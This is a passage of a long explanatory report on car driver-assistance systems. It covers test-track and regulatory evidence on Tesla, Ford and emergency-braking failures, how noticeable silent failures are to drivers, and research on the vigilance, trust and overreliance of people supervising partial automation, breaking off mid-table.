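In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) tested this situation on a closed track. They borrowed three 2018 Tesla Model 3s through a car-sharing service and drove each ten times into a simulated work zone at 25 mph with Autopilot on. A solid yellow line directed traffic from the right-hand lane into the centre lane, while the original dashed white lines remained visible. Seven cones blocked the right-hand lane beyond the lane shift. The test driver behaved as if distracted and steered away only when a collision was imminent.

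The same person drove three Teslas of the same model and year through the same course, ten times each. Two of the cars avoided the cones on every run, while the third never steered away from them. The cars issued no alert in 47% of the 30 runs. Tesla did not design Autopilot for construction sites, but the researchers had expected every car to alert the driver immediately and steer clear.

The car that failed with the cones also did worst on a public motorway. The researchers drove each car at 70 mph with Autopilot on and divided the driving into cycles. Each cycle ended when the driver responded to the car's prompt to put a hand on the wheel. A cycle counted as a failure if the car drove unsafely, for instance by running onto the rumble strip at the edge of the road. Seven of the worst car's 23 cycles were failures, compared with none of the 126 cycles in the other two cars.

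Three cars are too few to show how common such differences are, and the experiment does not identify their cause, which might be calibration, wear or software. Still, the results are a reason for caution about single-car tests. Bauchwitz and Cummings found that none of the main official test programmes of the time specified how to sample cars so that the results would hold for others of the same model. They also warned that a software update to cars already on the road could introduce new faults.

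In the best-known road test, the American Automobile Association (AAA) reported in 2020 that cars with partial automation had some kind of problem about every eight miles over some 4,000 miles of driving. Those cars' successors run different software, so the figure is not a current failure rate.

### Crossing traffic, motorcycles and people on foot

Cruise control and lane centring were first developed for following other cars along a motorway, and they work worst when traffic behaves differently. DEKRA's list of problem situations, as reported by The Auto Channel, includes cross traffic at junctions, cyclists and pedestrians in towns, heavy rain and snow, and stopped emergency vehicles with flashing lights.

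Crossing traffic is difficult partly because radar measures an object's speed only towards or away from the sensor. A car crossing at a right angle directly ahead therefore produces the same frequency shift as a parked car. There is also little time to react, because a car 4.5 metres long travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) crosses a lane 3.6 metres wide in about half a second. To brake in time, the software must predict that the car will enter the lane.

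A motorcycle returns a weaker radar echo than a car and fills a much smaller part of the camera image. It may also travel near the edge of its lane, where the software has more trouble telling which lane it is in. At night, the gap between a car's two tail lights appears to widen as the car gets closer, which helps the system estimate distance from the camera image. Distance is harder to estimate from a motorcycle's single tail light.

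Pedestrians often appear with little warning, and DEKRA gives the example of people stepping out between parked cars. Darkness shortens the warning further. Suppose dipped headlights reveal a pedestrian in dark clothing at 50 metres. Without braking, a car at 45 mph would reach the pedestrian in 2.5 seconds. It needs about 21 metres for a full emergency stop, so it can take more than a second to recognise the pedestrian and still stop in time. At 70 mph, it would reach the pedestrian in 1.6 seconds and needs the whole 50 metres to stop, which leaves no time for recognition. Ford's pedestrian braking does not work above 50 mph anyway.

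Emergency vehicles combine several of these difficulties. They are often stopped in a live lane, sometimes at an angle that hides the familiar shape of a car's rear. Their lights help human drivers but can change the brightness and colour of a camera's image from one frame to the next, which makes it harder for the software to track the vehicle steadily. People are also often on foot nearby.

### Speed limits and traffic lights

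A car can also break the law when no obstacle is involved. Its camera may read a speed limit sign for an exit road, miss one behind a lorry, or apply a time-restricted limit at the wrong time. Its map may be out of date. Because the Mach-E gives the camera's reading precedence over the map, a misread sign can change the car's speed even if the map is right. None of the car's recorders store the detected speed limit, so these errors are hard to investigate afterwards.

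Speed limits that change with the time of day can be a problem even for driverless cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition from a member of the public asking the agency to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the limit in active school zones. The petition is based on three videos, and NHTSA began reviewing it in October 2026 to decide whether an investigation is justified. In a supervised car, the driver would have to notice both the sign and the car's failure to slow down.

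Traffic lights became an issue when partial automation moved from motorways into cities. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2.88 million cars into traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report on the Chinese site 新浪汽车, NHTSA was initially reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Other reports concerned lane changes into oncoming traffic, and NHTSA also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings.

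These numbers show a kind of failure that emergency braking is poorly suited to correct. A car that runs a red light may have a clear road ahead until the crossing traffic arrives. The numbers cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out unreported violations and the miles driven with the system on.

NHTSA opened the inquiry as a preliminary evaluation, which it must upgrade to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. In 2026 it upgraded a separate inquiry into whether the same system detects poor visibility, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports.

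### What track tests cover

For about a decade, most independent results on emergency braking have come from Euro NCAP, NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. All three test the same basic situations, in which the vehicle ahead is stopped, moving more slowly or starting to brake. The table gives the top speeds for these tests and for Euro NCAP's cut-out test, as reported by the NTSB.

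| Programme | What the test car meets | Top speed of the test car |
|---|---|---|
| US NCAP, when Ford built the 2022 Mach-E | Stopped vehicle | 45 mph for the warning, 25 mph for braking |
| IIHS, until 2025 | Stopped vehicle | 25 mph |
| IIHS, protocol of April 2025 | Vehicle ahead | 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP | Stopped vehicle | 50 mph |
| Euro NCAP, assisted driving (2024) | Moving vehicle revealed by a cut-out | 56 mph |

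The 2022 Mach-E performed well in all three organisations' tests, but those results are of little help in explaining the Ford crashes, which happened at 72 and 75 mph in the dark. A car takes about three times as far to stop from 74 mph as from 43 mph, so it has to recognise the obstacle from farther away.

At town speeds in good light, cars now mostly stop for a stationary vehicle ahead. Progress at higher speeds is slower. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, model-year 2025 cars still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. No comparable public series of tests shows how far newer partial automation has improved on the cars of 2020 in handling misleading lane lines or crossing traffic.

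### The US emergency-braking standard

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the 20 carmakers that promised in 2016 to install automatic emergency braking in the United States have now done so on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, including heavy pickups and large vans. A new federal standard, FMVSS 127, would add demanding requirements for how well the braking works.

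NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and made minor corrections that November. The corrected version, Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires forward collision warning and emergency braking for both vehicles and pedestrians on all new light vehicles. The NTSB describes the main performance requirements:

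- **Up to 62 mph,** the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one.
- **From 62 to 90 mph,** the brakes must come on, but the standard does not specify by how much they must reduce the speed of impact.
- **Up to 45 mph,** the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian.

The requirements also apply at night with dipped headlights, so a car that met them would have to recognise a stationary vehicle in the dark at highway speed. Ford's staff did not expect current systems to do this.

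Braking can greatly reduce the risk of serious injury even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph must begin full braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the same point would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites a study of US crashes in which the probability of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. However, the standard does not require the faster car to start braking that early, so the actual benefit above 62 mph is uncertain.

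The standard also does not address several of the failures described above. Its vehicle tests cover only the three familiar situations with a vehicle ahead, not crossing traffic. It regulates emergency braking but not cruise control, so a carmaker could comply and still keep a rule like Ford's 65 mph limit. The emergency brake would then have to do all the braking, later and harder than a good driver would.

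The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in April that the litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 and to give small manufacturers until September 2032. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In 2023, by contrast, the agency had cited its own 2020 research as evidence that testing at higher speeds was practicable. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, and it proposes a procedure to verify that a car can detect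 a fault in its emergency braking and alert the driver.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. It found the decision especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The public has 60 days from publication to comment on the proposal, and the deadline remains September 2029 until NHTSA adopts it.

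## Which failures are hardest for a driver to notice?

In a silent failure, the system keeps driving, or stops helping, without warning the driver. If a car under partial automation drives towards an obstacle it has not detected, the steering stays steady and the display looks normal, whereas a driver who hears a chime when the car hands back control at least knows that something has changed. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe the typical silent failure as one in which the car misses a hazard, or plans a path that conflicts with it, and issues no takeover request. They think such failures are probably more common at Level 2 than failures with a takeover request, but they give no count.

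### Silent failures, known limits and misuse

In an announced failure, the car alerts the driver. The Mach-E, for example, chimes when it cancels cruise control because dirt has blocked the radar. An alert is useful only if it leaves the driver time to act, so one that comes half a second before impact doesn't help.

A known limit is a situation that the maker left out of the design. When Ford's cruise control does not respond to a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, it is working as designed under its 65 mph rule, but a driver who has never heard of the rule cannot tell this from a malfunction. Telling drivers about a limit may not be enough. *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures* (Nilsson, Strand and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1995 simulator study in which five of ten drivers ran into a stationary queue, even though they had read that their cruise control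 did not respond to such queues.

Misuse means that the driver uses the system improperly, for instance by reading messages while it steers. Misuse and silent failure often occur together, because a distracted driver is most likely to miss a failure that occurs without an audible warning.

### What there is to notice

Apart from warnings, how easily a driver can spot a failure depends partly on how suddenly it begins. A jolt attracts attention, but a change spread over half a minute may not. It also depends on whether the function fails completely, since a system that still does some of its job looks much like one that is working.

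Failures are harder to notice when they don't change the car's motion. A driver can feel the car swerve or accelerate without reason. But if the car fails to brake, it carries on as before, and the driver can recognise the failure only by knowing that it should have braked by now.

### Four cruise control failures in a simulator

Nilsson and colleagues, a Swedish team that included researchers from Chalmers University of Technology, compared four failures of adaptive cruise control. The 48 drivers, none of whom regularly used adaptive cruise control, drove a moving simulator with a Volvo cabin on a simulated highway with a limit of 110 km/h (68 mph). The system kept a two-second gap to the car ahead and gave no warning when it failed. The researchers had not told the drivers that it would fail.

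Each driver experienced two of the four failures. Before each failure, they drove through the same situation with the cruise control working properly. In the two braking failures, the car ahead braked at 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s², until it stopped. Pressing the brake or the cruise control button immediately ended any of the failures.

| Failure | Time until collision if the driver did nothing | Changed lane | Slowed down | Collided |
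|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted acceleration of 0.1 g | 10 s | 14 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| No braking | Just over 5 s | 16 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Braking too weak | 8 to 9 s | 10 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Set speed exceeded | No collision | Not counted | 14 of 22 | Not applicable |

The table leaves out five drivers who were already changing lane when a braking failure began, and five runs that the simulator stopped because the driver had lost control while braking or steering hard. Three of the five stopped runs involved unwanted acceleration, so the table's zero for that failure understates its danger.

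In the speeding failure, the vehicle ahead accelerated to 150 km/h (93 mph) over 28 seconds, and the car followed it. Eight of the 22 drivers did nothing within 30 seconds. The others responded an average of 15 seconds after the car first exceeded 110 km/h. The acceleration was only about 0.04 g, less than half of that in the unwanted acceleration failure. The gap to the vehicle ahead also stayed at a normal two seconds, so a driver who judged the system by its gap would have found nothing wrong.

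Most drivers who avoided a collision did so by changing lane rather than braking. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that these drivers steered because they had come to regard speed as the system's job and steering as their own. Changing lane could be a problem on a real road if the next lane is occupied. The researchers had disabled the simulator's accelerator pedal, which may have encouraged lane changes by making drivers feel less responsible for speed.

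### Why weak braking can fool a driver

Three times as many drivers crashed when the car braked too weakly as when it did not brake at all, although they had longer to react. Nilsson and colleagues believe the initial braking convinced drivers that the system was working, and that they realised too late that the braking was too weak.

A weakened system can brake convincingly and still fail to prevent a crash. If it brakes at a steady 2.3 m/s², the car is calculated to hit the stopped vehicle after 8.8 seconds at about 37 km/h, close to what happened in the experiment. The table compares this with no braking, with times measured from when the car ahead begins to brake.

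| Seconds elapsed | Time gap, no braking | Time to collision, no braking | Time gap, weak braking | Time to collision, weak braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 s | 6.8 s | 2.2 s | 17.9 s |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 2.3 s | 7.4 s |
| 6 | Already collided | Already collided | 1.9 s | 3.3 s |

The time gap to the car ahead halves within four seconds if the car doesn't brake, but with weak braking it stays near the usual two seconds for about six seconds, because the car's speed falls along with the distance. The problem then shows only in the time to collision, which drivers have to judge from how quickly the car ahead grows in the windscreen.

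If the car brakes weakly, a driver in this example who notices the problem can wait about 8.2 seconds before braking fully and still stop in time, compared with about 4.3 seconds if the car does not brake at all. In the experiment, the drivers who avoided a collision also kept larger safety margins when the car braked weakly.

Weak braking also made the crashes milder, with an average impact speed of 36 km/h, compared with 82 km/h when the system didn't brake at all. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so each collision without braking involved about five times as much energy. After accounting for the share of drivers who crashed, complete failure was still worse, with about 1.7 times as much crash energy per driver. Although partial failure is harder to notice, Nilsson and colleagues conclude that a faulty cruise control should brake as hard as it still can and make the driver aware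 of the failure.

The result comes from small groups. If the two braking failures were equally hard to handle, a difference this large would still turn up by chance in about one in twenty such experiments. Results also vary widely among the other simulator studies that Nilsson and colleagues cite. In one, 30% of drivers crashed when cruise control failed to slow the car at all, twice the share in the Swedish experiment. In another, cruise control reached its normal braking limit of 0.28 g, which was not enough to keep a safe gap, and all 16 drivers took over in time. So drivers do not always miss weak braking, and the percentages are not estimates of what would happen on a real road.

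### Slow drift and steering that drops out

Steering failures differ in how much time they leave the driver to react. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. If lane centring stops working on a straight road at 30 m/s (67 mph) while the car is pointing 0.1 degrees off the lane's direction, the car drifts 5 centimetres a second and reaches the line after about 16 seconds. At 0.5 degrees, it takes about three seconds. In a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car reaches the outer line 1.4 seconds after its wheels straighten.

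The slowest drifts are the hardest to notice, although they are also the easiest to correct. Lane centring always wanders a little, so the first few seconds of a drift look normal. A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel the steering motor's torque disappear, but a hands-free driver has to see the drift.

According to a review by Wang and colleagues, Louw and colleagues found that when lane keeping failed silently, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. The review also describes a model by Mole and colleagues in which the time drivers take to respond to silent failures varies systematically with the situation and the driver. A single average response time is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much warning drivers need.

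Steering assistance can also stop working while adaptive cruise control stays on. The car still holds its speed and its distance from the car ahead, so most of the driver's experience is unchanged. This can lead to mode confusion, where the driver is wrong about which functions are on or what the car will do next.

Mode confusion can occur even when the car works as designed and its display is correct. When hard steering around a pothole silently puts BlueCruise on standby, a driver who does not look at the display may believe the car is still steering. A driver pressing the accelerator may likewise expect the cruise control to brake. A driver who makes either mistake leaves part of the driving undone.

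Drivers can also know which mode the system is in but misjudge what it will do. *How to maximize the road safety benefits of ADAS?* (Tsapi, van der Linde and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cruise control that has been following a slower car into a roundabout. When that car exits, the system may accelerate to its set speed while the driver's car is still in the roundabout.

### An obstacle the car has not detected

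An undetected stopped car gives the driver the least evidence of all. While the road ahead is clear, holding the set speed is correct. It remains correct as the obstacle comes into view, until the point where a working system would start to brake. The driver then has until the last moment for an emergency stop:

time to notice and react = speed ÷ 2 × (1 ÷ system's usual braking − 1 ÷ driver's hardest braking)

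At 31.3 m/s (70 mph), a system that brakes at 3.5 m/s² should start braking 140 metres from an obstacle. If it doesn't, a driver who can brake at 9.8 m/s² must brake fully by 50 metres. The car travels between those two points in 2.9 seconds, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 1.4 seconds to decide that the car is not going to stop.

If the system normally brakes at a gentler 2 m/s², it starts earlier and the window grows to 6.2 seconds. Cruise control that usually brakes early and gently is therefore easier to supervise, because the driver can tell sooner that it has failed to brake. Drivers who brake as soon as they see a stopped car, instead of waiting to see what the system does, avoid the problem.

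Something similar can happen to people driving by hand if they rely on warnings. Mahr, Cao and colleagues, in *What if it Suddenly Fails?*, had 32 people drive along a simulated highway at 120 km/h (75 mph) and respond to obstacles by braking or changing lane. The drivers failed in 19.1% of the manoeuvres when they first drove without assistance, then in only 1.4% when a system warned them of obstacles in advance. The system sometimes gave false alarms but never missed an obstacle until the very end, when two appeared without a warning and the drivers failed in 70.3% of the manoeuvres.

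The obstacles became visible at 70 metres, about 2.1 seconds away, both in the unassisted drive and in the final test. At the first unannounced obstacle, 23 of the 32 drivers did not react at all. By the second, drivers were looking for obstacles themselves again, and all of them tried to change lane, the right response. More than half still failed, presumably because they reacted too late. The simulated road had no other traffic and the system had been almost perfect, so the experiment probably exaggerates how completely drivers rely on warnings. But it does show that drivers can be worse off when a warning system misses an obstacle than when they have no warning system.

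Some hazards are hidden until very late. Wang and colleagues distinguish hazards that a driver can see developing from those that only the surroundings suggest, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. In their simulator, the parked car was the only clue and was visible from about 70 metres. Drivers who watch only for their own car's mistakes will notice nothing until the pedestrian steps out. They have to expect the hazard before their car could have detected it.

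### Tesla cameras in glare, fog and dust

In poor visibility, the car can miss what is ahead and also fail to detect that its cameras are no longer reliable, all without warning the driver. US regulators have been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, since October 2024.

FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when conditions degrade the cameras' view and alert the driver, who would otherwise get no warning. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in reduced visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal.

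In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The number may be higher, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

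Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", a method of processing camera data that it said eliminated the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when the detection update had gone out or which cars had it.

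NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 cars on the same day. In the opening document, it raised concerns about the updated software as well as the original, and added six more recent incidents to examine.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), says the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter focuses on conditions the car cannot clear and excludes rain and darkness that it can handle with its wipers and headlights.

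The letter asks Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and to provide any tests of the change. A driver who is looking at the road, as they should be, is more likely to miss a change on the screen than a sound, though a quieter alert can make sense if a system gives many false ones. The letter also asks about Tesla's marketing, including a post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over in fog.

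NHTSA also wants material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) suggests that the document almost certainly describes situations that radar catches and cameras miss, but this is a guess from the document's title. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed and ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal.

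Glare and dust barely affect radar, so in these conditions it could supply independent evidence of a vehicle ahead. A camera-only system has to assess the quality of its view from the same images it uses to drive. A washed-out image in which no car is visible can look much like an image of an empty road.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including the one about the radar document. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that NHTSA had sought a recall or closed the case.

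### Do cars report their own failures?

Tsapi and colleagues concluded that six common systems almost never notify the driver when they fail to work. The six were emergency braking, speed assistance, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, driver monitoring and a signal that flashes the car's lights during hard braking to warn traffic behind. The engineering consultancy Royal HaskoningDHV led the work, with the Dutch institute TNO and HAN University of Applied Sciences, for the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), a federation of motoring organisations.

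The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The researchers relied mainly on existing literature, and they note in a footnote that they found almost no information about failure messages except for adaptive cruise control, where Volvo does notify drivers when the radar or camera malfunctions. This shows that makers had published very little on the subject by 2020, but not that their cars fail to warn drivers.

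Cars report a broken or blocked sensor, but they cannot report an object they have missed, because software that had detected the object well enough to report it could have braked for it. A car could in principle detect some other failures, such as a dazzled camera or lane lines that no longer match the map, but it may not. Better displays could help with these failures, and could also let drivers compare what the car has detected with what they can see.

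### Failures ranked by how noticeable they are

The table lists the failures from easiest to hardest to notice. No experiment has compared all of them, so the order is a judgement based on the studies above and on what a driver can see, hear or feel. It assumes the driver is watching the road.

| Failure | What makes it easy or hard to notice | Cue for an attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| System switches off with a chime | The car announces it | The chime and the display |
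| Braking for nothing | Sudden and strong | Deceleration with a clear road ahead |
| Unwanted acceleration | The driver can feel it | Speed rises while the gap shrinks |
| No braking behind a slowing car | The gap closes quickly | Brake lights ahead, but no deceleration |
| Steering drops out in a bend | Quick, but speed control seems normal | The car runs towards the outer line |
| Slow drift on a straight road | Looks like normal wandering at first | The car keeps moving towards the same line |
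| Braking too weakly | The car seems to be coping | The car ahead keeps growing in the windscreen |
| Gradual speeding behind another car | The gap stays normal | The speedometer and the last speed limit sign |
| Cameras degraded by glare, fog or dust | The car may drive normally until something is in the way | The driver's own view is poor |
| Undetected stopped vehicle | Holding speed looks correct until the last few seconds | Cars ahead swerve, hazard lights flash, or braking has not begun at the usual distance |
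| Emergency braking unavailable without a warning | No effect until an emergency | Usually none while driving |

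## Why do people supervise automation poorly?

Even when a failure is noticeable, the driver must be watching the road and ready to act. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes it hard for people to stay this alert and prepared. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators.

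The operators' main remaining job was to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. When a fault did occur, they had to take over in unusual conditions, with skills that had faded because the machine did the everyday work. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) states that the same problem occurs in cars, where the better the automation is, the less attention drivers pay and the less able they are to resume control. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) adds that drivers get little training in supervising the automation.

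Drivers probably lose their skills slowly, because most still steer by hand on ordinary streets. Their attention can fade within a single trip.

### Attention on a long, quiet drive

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) measured it by having people watch for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. By the end, the drivers detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start (Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018) and tended to react more slowly. In a follow-up study, the decline was as much as 21% (Auto Dealer Today's *Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time*, 2019).

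A modest fall in the number of hazards drivers detect can mean a large rise in the number they miss. If drivers detect 90 of every 100 hazards at first and then detect 30% fewer, they detect 63, and the number they miss rises from 10 to 37.

The drivers in the first study weren't relaxing. They rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged.

People also become less vigilant when they drive by hand. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) compares the two modes. Drivers did about equally well overall in both, but they got worse faster under automation, with more false alarms and more trouble telling hazards from harmless events. They responded by pressing a button, so the experiment did not test whether they would have braked in time.

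Supervising can also make a tired driver sleepy. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, 59 people each completed two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, one driving manually and one supervising a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. Supervising brought out sleepiness that manual driving had hidden, so someone who feels fine when setting off might not become drowsy until after they switch on the automation.

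These percentages may not carry over to real roads. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found that the tasks had little in common with the tasks that produced the classic laboratory finding. Instructions and surroundings also differed greatly between simulator and road experiments.

### Rare hazards

Drivers also miss hazards because they don't expect them. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022, *Taking prevalence effects on the road*) showed people third-of-a-second dashcam clips and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as sudden braking or a pedestrian or animal on the road. After each clip, participants learned whether they were right.

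| Share of clips with a hazard | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 4% | 39.7% |
| 10% | 36.6% |
| 1% | 56.9% |

The first two rows come from one group of 16 people and the last two from a second group of 32. At 1%, each person saw only five hazards, so the 57% is based on about 160 views. Half of the second group had read a warning that people often miss rare events and should look out for them, but the warning made no significant difference.

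The participants could still tell hazards from harmless scenes about as well as before. But they had become less willing to report one, much as a carmaker raises the threshold for emergency braking to avoid needless stops. When hazards fell from 50% to 4% of clips, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%.

Among 500 clips with 20 hazards, a viewer who is more willing to report a hazard would miss about 4 and raise about 41 false alarms, while a more reluctant viewer would miss about 8 and raise about 7 false alarms. Greater reluctance cuts total errors by two-thirds but doubles the misses, and on a road a miss is far more dangerous than a false alarm.

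Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. Even in the most dangerous quarter of the clips, people missed at least twice as many hazards when hazards were rare.

The effect depends partly on feedback. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they were right, misses rose only from 23.6% to 26.6%, which could easily be chance. Nobody gives real drivers this feedback, but Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers get it themselves whenever they brake and then realise they did not need to. A supervisor who takes over and then sees that the car was already slowing gets the same feedback.

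### Trust after thousands of uneventful miles

A long run of good performance is a sensible reason to trust a machine, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If dangerous failures occur at random, on average once every 10,000 miles, a driver has about a 61% chance of covering 5,000 miles without one. Even after 10,000 miles without a failure, the driver cannot rule out a rate of about one every 3,300 miles at the usual 95% confidence level. Most drivers would feel more certain than that after a year without trouble.

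The failures drivers notice can also mislead them. One Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described the car braking from 80 mph to about 40 for no reason on an interstate, and didn't use the system for about a month afterward. When the car fails to detect an object beside the road, the driver feels nothing and never learns that the car would also have failed to detect it in the lane. A driver's trust can therefore fall after an annoying failure but keep growing when dangerous failures go unnoticed.

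Overreliance means using automation without watching it properly, or using it where it wasn't designed to work. Experienced drivers do it too. According to the NTSB, one of the two overreliant Ford drivers had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and understood the system's limits.

In the clearest experiment on trust, reported in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 76 people supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes on a Swedish test track as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The automation was really a person driving from the back seat. The researchers had told the drivers that they must supervise throughout and that the car might not handle objects in the lane.

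The car ahead then changed lane, revealing a bin bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fully on a dry road would have stopped in about 48 metres.

Victor and colleagues report that 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Asked afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Some never put their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed had noticed the object but had not understood that they were responsible for avoiding it.

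The results for the two objects fit this explanation. Drivers showed surprise earlier at the inflatable car than at the bag, but they did not steer sooner, and about the same share crashed. Attention still mattered, as 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the previous half-hour.

All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, when someone who had just swerved would naturally remember having doubts. People may also trust a car more on a test track, with researchers on board, than they would on a motorway.

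### Habits that form over weeks

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab have followed drivers over longer periods on public roads. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. The car was fitted with cameras and other instruments.

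In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures replace lower ones that contained coding errors. The exact ratios are uncertain because the sample was so small.

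With cruise control alone, the same drivers were no more disengaged than when driving by hand, and sometimes less. This suggests that having to steer does much to keep drivers attentive.

A larger study of the same model covered 29 drivers in three groups, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted over the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, possibly because the researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways.

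In another study, 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings about attention, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to keep the warnings from escalating, usually by nudging the wheel, but they were looking away and doing other things more often around the time of the warnings.

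Some people knowingly supervise automation poorly. In 103 interviews with Tesla users that Mukherjee and colleagues discuss, some users admitted to deliberately using the system in ways Tesla did not intend, while others did so because they were inexperienced or unsure of the system's limits.

None of this evidence measures crash rates. Drivers may wait for an empty stretch of road before eating, and IIHS concedes that the effect of many short lapses on safety is hard to measure.

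### Seeing a hazard and reacting to it

Drivers also react later when they have not been steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph, both by hand and with hands-free automation, while eye trackers recorded when they first looked at each hazard.

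The drivers looked at the three real hazards about equally early in both modes. The table shows when they first braked or steered, measured from the moment each event became an actual hazard.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
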